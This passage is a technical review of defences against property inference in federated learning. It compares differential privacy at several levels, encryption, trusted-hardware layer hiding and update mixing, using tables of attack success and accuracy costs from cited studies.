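The protection that differential privacy guarantees depends on which datasets count as neighbours. In record-level differential privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one record, such as one photo, while in participant-level differential privacy they differ in all of one participant's data.

The record-level guarantee weakens as the number of differing records grows. Without δ, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. With δ, the allowance for failure grows too. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the target has 440 photos. An adversary guessing whether a particular photo is among them can be right at most 52.5% of the time. If ten photos differ, ε is 1 and the limit is 73%. If the question is whether half of the target's photos show sunglasses, 220 photos differ and ε is 22, which allows practically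 perfect accuracy.

For attacks that infer sensitive attributes, *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that differential privacy doesn't directly prevent leaks of statistical patterns, because it is meant to preserve information about a population while protecting individuals. The paper adds that noise in the gradients can sometimes even strengthen the link between certain neurons and a sensitive attribute.

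Institutions could also choose a level in between and protect each person. *ULDP-FL* (2023) covers the case where one person has records at several institutions, such as a patient treated at three hospitals. It limits how much one person's combined records can change the sum of the updates, and the institutions add noise scaled to that limit. This suits a question such as "is Alice in the photos?", because the guarantee covers all of Alice's photos together. The noise has to hide one person rather than one hospital, so the defence could perhaps work with a few institutions that each have many patients. But the institutions would need to know which records belong to each person, and the guarantee wouldn't hide a property that many people share.

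Each institution in this scheme adds only its share of the noise, and a curious one can subtract its own share along with its update. This leaves 90% of the noise variance with ten institutions but only 50% with two.

### Why participant-level noise needs a crowd

The usual method for protecting whole participants appears in *Fed-IGTD* (2026), a system for institutions that train on tables converted into images. The server shortens any update longer than a fixed length S, adds up the updates, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to S, and applies the average to the model. If z is the noise scale, every entry of the average over K participants gets noise with a standard deviation of

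$$\frac{zS}{K}$$

The noise added to the sum must be large enough to hide any one participant's update, and how large that update can be doesn't depend on the number of participants. The useful part of the sum grows as participants join, so the noise becomes smaller relative to it. For the same privacy guarantee per round, an average over 3,000 participants contains a hundredth as much noise as an average over 30.

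For their face classifier, Naseri and colleagues list z = 0.7 and S = 10. The formula then gives this much noise per parameter in every round:

| Participants | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.023 |
| 3,000 | 0.0023 |

The parameters of a network like this one are typically a few hundredths in size. Each round would shift them by several times their own size with 30 participants, but only slightly with 3,000.

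This calculation assumes that the participants either trust the server to add the noise or use secure aggregation, so that each can add a small share. If each participant instead adds the full amount before sending its update, the noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of K, so averaging over 3,000 participants leaves a tenth of the noise left by averaging over 30. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025) proves that, for a fixed guarantee to each participant, the joint model improves as more participants join.

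Melis and colleagues tried to train a gender classifier on LFW with participant-level differential privacy. The classifier didn't converge with any number of participants they tried, up to 30. They concluded that the method gives reasonable accuracy only with thousands of participants or more, as in the language models for which McMahan and colleagues had developed it.

The number of participants needed depends on the model and the task, though. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) trained a search-ranking system with and without privacy noise at ε = 4.5. The noise made the rankings much worse with 10 participants, but made little or no difference with 100 or 1,000.

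*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) argues that participant-level privacy is a poor fit for small groups of institutions, partly because they lose more accuracy under it. It proposes that each institution set its own record-level guarantee instead. That may be sensible for protecting individual patients, but it gives up the participant-level guarantee, which would cover property inference.

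### The test with 5 to 30 participants

Naseri and colleagues got models to converge with both kinds of noise by accepting weaker privacy guarantees, with ε = 10.7 at the record level and ε = 8.1 at the participant level. They attacked the gender classifier as before.

| Participants | AUC: no noise | AUC: record-level | AUC: participant-level | Model accuracy: no noise | Model accuracy: record-level | Model accuracy: participant-level |
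|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 90% | 83% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 89% | 81% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 87% | 78% | 79% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 81% | 68% | 73% |

The noise reduced the joint model's accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points across all the group sizes tested and hardly affected the attack. Going from 5 to 10 participants reduced the attack's AUC far more than either kind of noise did.

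The participant-level result is less surprising given the accuracy limit, since ε = 8.1 allows an adversary to be right 99.97% of the time. Naseri and colleagues also tried ε = 4.7, which still allows 99.1%. At that level, the noise had already reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to between 51% and 59%, while the guarantee was still far too weak to be useful.

The guarantee may be even weaker for property inference. Participant-level privacy accounting often compares training with and without a participant, but a property inference adversary compares two versions of the same participant's dataset, one with the property and one without. *Fed-IGTD* gives S as the maximum effect on the sum in both cases. But two updates of length S that point in opposite directions differ by 2S, so replacing one dataset with another can double ε.

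Noise can reduce an attack's accuracy even when ε is large and the formal privacy guarantee is therefore weak. In a test with four participants who trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, Naseri and colleagues reduced the accuracy of active membership inference by a fellow participant from 75% to 55% with record-level noise (ε = 8.6) and to 52% with participant-level noise (ε = 5.8). The noise probably hid the small trace of a single photo but not the larger trace of a property that many photos share.

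The guarantee may also have been weaker than ε = 8.1, because privacy loss accumulates over rounds. By the standard accounting, which *Fed-IGTD* also uses, a noise scale of 0.7 gives an ε of about 8 for a single round in which everyone takes part. If all participants took part in all 300 rounds, as they did in the experiments by Melis and colleagues, ε would exceed 400. Keeping it at 8.1 would require about 17 times as much noise. This could explain why Naseri and colleagues' models converged and Melis and colleagues' didn't.

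The classifier's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the listed settings. With five participants, those settings imply noise of 1.4 per parameter in every round, yet the classifier was still 85% accurate. The accuracy lost to participant-level noise also grew from 5 points with five participants to 8 points with 30, although the noise in the average should have fallen to a sixth. The noise may have been lighter than the settings suggest, so the experiment shows that the noise used didn't stop the attack, but not how a strong participant-level guarantee would perform.

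In *Whispers of Data* (2025), a server estimated the mix of labels in a participant's data by simulating participants. Stronger noise made the estimates less accurate but also made the joint model much less usable. A server that knew how much noise the participants added could offset part of the protection by adding the same noise to its simulated participants.

### Hiding some or all of the model

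Encryption can hide the updates without adding noise. In some designs, the model stays encrypted throughout training, and the participants can decrypt it only by acting together. A curious participant then has no gradients to analyse, whether the group has two members or 200, and can only attack the finished model. The owners of a language model could also adjust what the model writes before releasing it. But computing on encrypted numbers is slow and requires a lot of communication, and the approximations it needs can make the model less accurate.

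Mazzone and colleagues tried to save time by encrypting only the layers that leak most. This worked for membership inference, where the last layer usually leaks far more than the others. In one case, encrypting a single layer made training about four times as fast as encrypting everything and reduced the attack's advantage over guessing by a factor of 17.8. For attacks that reconstruct inputs, they argue that hiding the first layer is enough to stop the methods they examined.

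They found no such layer for property inference. These are the attack's accuracies for each layer alone in their four training runs on LFW:

| Training run | Convolutional 1 | Convolutional 2 | Convolutional 3 | Dense 1 | Dense 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 81% | 88% | 95% | 82% |
| 2 | 60% | 74% | 72% | 53% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 70% | 79% | 66% | 56% |
| 4 | 87% | 93% | 92% | 100% | 96% |

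The most revealing layer was the first dense layer in two runs, the second convolutional layer in another and the third convolutional layer in the remaining one. A group that hid the first dense layer would have removed the biggest leak in runs 1 and 4, but in run 2 it would have hidden the least revealing layer. Even in run 1, the adversary could have reached 88% with the third convolutional layer. On a dataset of handwritten letters, the attack couldn't tell upper case from lower case with any combination of layers, so the leak also depends on the task and the property.

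Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, used hardware to hide layers instead. Many phones have a protected area in their processor that even the owner can't read. Most models are too big to fit in it, so their system, GradSec, puts only some layers there. They tested it against the attack by Melis and colleagues on a five-layer network trained on LFW, simulating the protection by deleting the hidden layers' entries from the adversary's gradient data.

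| Hidden layers | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Layers 3 and 4, fixed | 0.99 |
| Layers 3 to 5, fixed | 0.95 |
| Layers 2 to 5, fixed | 0.85 |
| Two adjacent layers, changing between rounds | 0.78 |
| Four adjacent layers, changing between rounds | 0.80 |

On a small single-board computer, hiding two layers at a time and changing which two made training about 58% slower, whereas hiding layers 2 to 5 throughout made it take 3.7 times as long. So hiding two changing layers seems both faster and safer than hiding four fixed ones.

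That advantage probably reflects a weak attacker. In the best version with two changing layers, the system hid layers 3 and 4 in about 60% of rounds. When it hid those two layers in every round, the attack had an AUC of 0.99. An adversary with a separate detector for the rounds that hide layers 3 and 4 should therefore do nearly as well as with no defence. Ait Messaoud and colleagues used one detector for all rounds and filled the gaps with average values. Their figure of 0.78 applies to that detector, so it isn't a safe estimate of the protection.

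### Mixing parts of updates

An intermediary can also mix parts of the participants' updates before the server sees them. In *MixNN* (Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues, 2021), the intermediary runs on protected hardware. It splits the updates by layer and builds new ones, each with layers from different participants. Each participant's copy of each layer still appears exactly once, so the average is the same and the joint model loses no accuracy.

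The researchers tested MixNN against a malicious server that sends participants a specially prepared model to infer a fact about each of them. In the CIFAR-10 test, the fact was which of three groups of image classes the participant preferred. In the other tests, it was the participant's gender.

| Data | Participants per round | Accuracy without mixing | Accuracy with mixing | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
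| CIFAR-10 photos | 16 | 100% | About 33% | 33% |
| MotionSense phone movements | 20 | About 80% | About 50% | 50% |
| MobiAct phone movements | 40 | About 94% | About 50% | 50% |
| LFW faces | 20 | About 66% | About 50% | 50% |

Adding noise to the updates instead lowered the joint model's accuracy by about 10 points on average and leaked much more than mixing.

These results measure attribution, because the server had to identify each participant's attribute correctly. Each layer the server receives still comes whole from one participant. Mazzone and colleagues' single-layer results suggest that a server could score each layer separately and learn that somebody's data has the property, without knowing whose. Boutet and colleagues don't test this attack.

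In *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues mix updates at a finer scale, without an intermediary. Two participants exchange a random half of their parameters in encrypted form, and each sends the server a mixture of both updates. The chance that any given set of u parameters from one participant stays together is $(1/2)^u$, or about one in 1,000 for ten parameters. Jebreel and colleagues argue that a detector trained on whole gradients would most likely misclassify such mixtures, but they don't measure this for property inference.

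If the server works out which two participants made an exchange, it can add their mixed messages to get the exact sum of their original updates. Only one other update then hides the target's. In the signal-and-noise model, a detector that does this has an AUC of about 0.98 for a single round, however many other pairs there are.

Like secure aggregation, neither kind of mixing helps against a curious participant, because it leaves the aggregate unchanged.

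### Recent defences

Defences from 2025 and 2026 mostly address attacks other than property inference. *United We Defend* (2026), which is designed against membership inference, lets some participants defend themselves as a coalition while the others do nothing. This could suit a small group that can't agree on one policy. Akarma and colleagues tested adding noise and dividing participants into isolated groups as ways to stop a server from recognising who sent an update. Smaller groups could make property inference easier, since fewer updates would hide the target's.

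*FedMeNF* tests its defence against property inference by having the server guess participants' car types. The test set has only 40 images, so one more correct answer raises the accuracy by 2.5 points. No defence from these two years seems to have been tested against property inference by a fellow participant as the number of participants varies.

The table compares the defences. "Any" means that the method itself doesn't depend on a large group.

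| Defence | Participants needed | Effect on the attack | Cost to the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending 10% of gradient entries | Any; tested with 2 | AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.84 for region and to 0.90 for gender | Not reported |
| Dropout | Any; tested with 2 | AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99 | AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 |
| Smaller vocabulary | Any; tested with 2 | Tested on membership inference only; precision on check-ins fell from 0.91 to 0.52 | AUC on check-ins fell from 0.64 to 0.50 |
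| Record-level noise | Any; tested with 5 to 30 | AUC fell by at most 0.02 at ε = 10.7 | 7 to 15 points of accuracy |
| Person-level noise | A few institutions with many people each | Should limit inferences about one person; untested here | Depends on the number of people |
| Participant-level noise | Probably thousands for image models | Strong limit if ε is small; AUC fell by at most 0.04 at a reported ε of 8.1 | 5 to 8 points at ε = 8.1; model close to useless at ε = 4.7 |
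| Hiding two changing layers | Any | AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.78 against one simple detector | None expected; training 58% slower |
| Encrypting the whole model during training | Any, from 2 | Removes the updates from view; the finished model can still leak | Some accuracy; much slower training |
| Mixing parts of updates | At least 2; tested with 16 to 40 | Server close to guessing whose data has the property; no effect on fellow participants | None |
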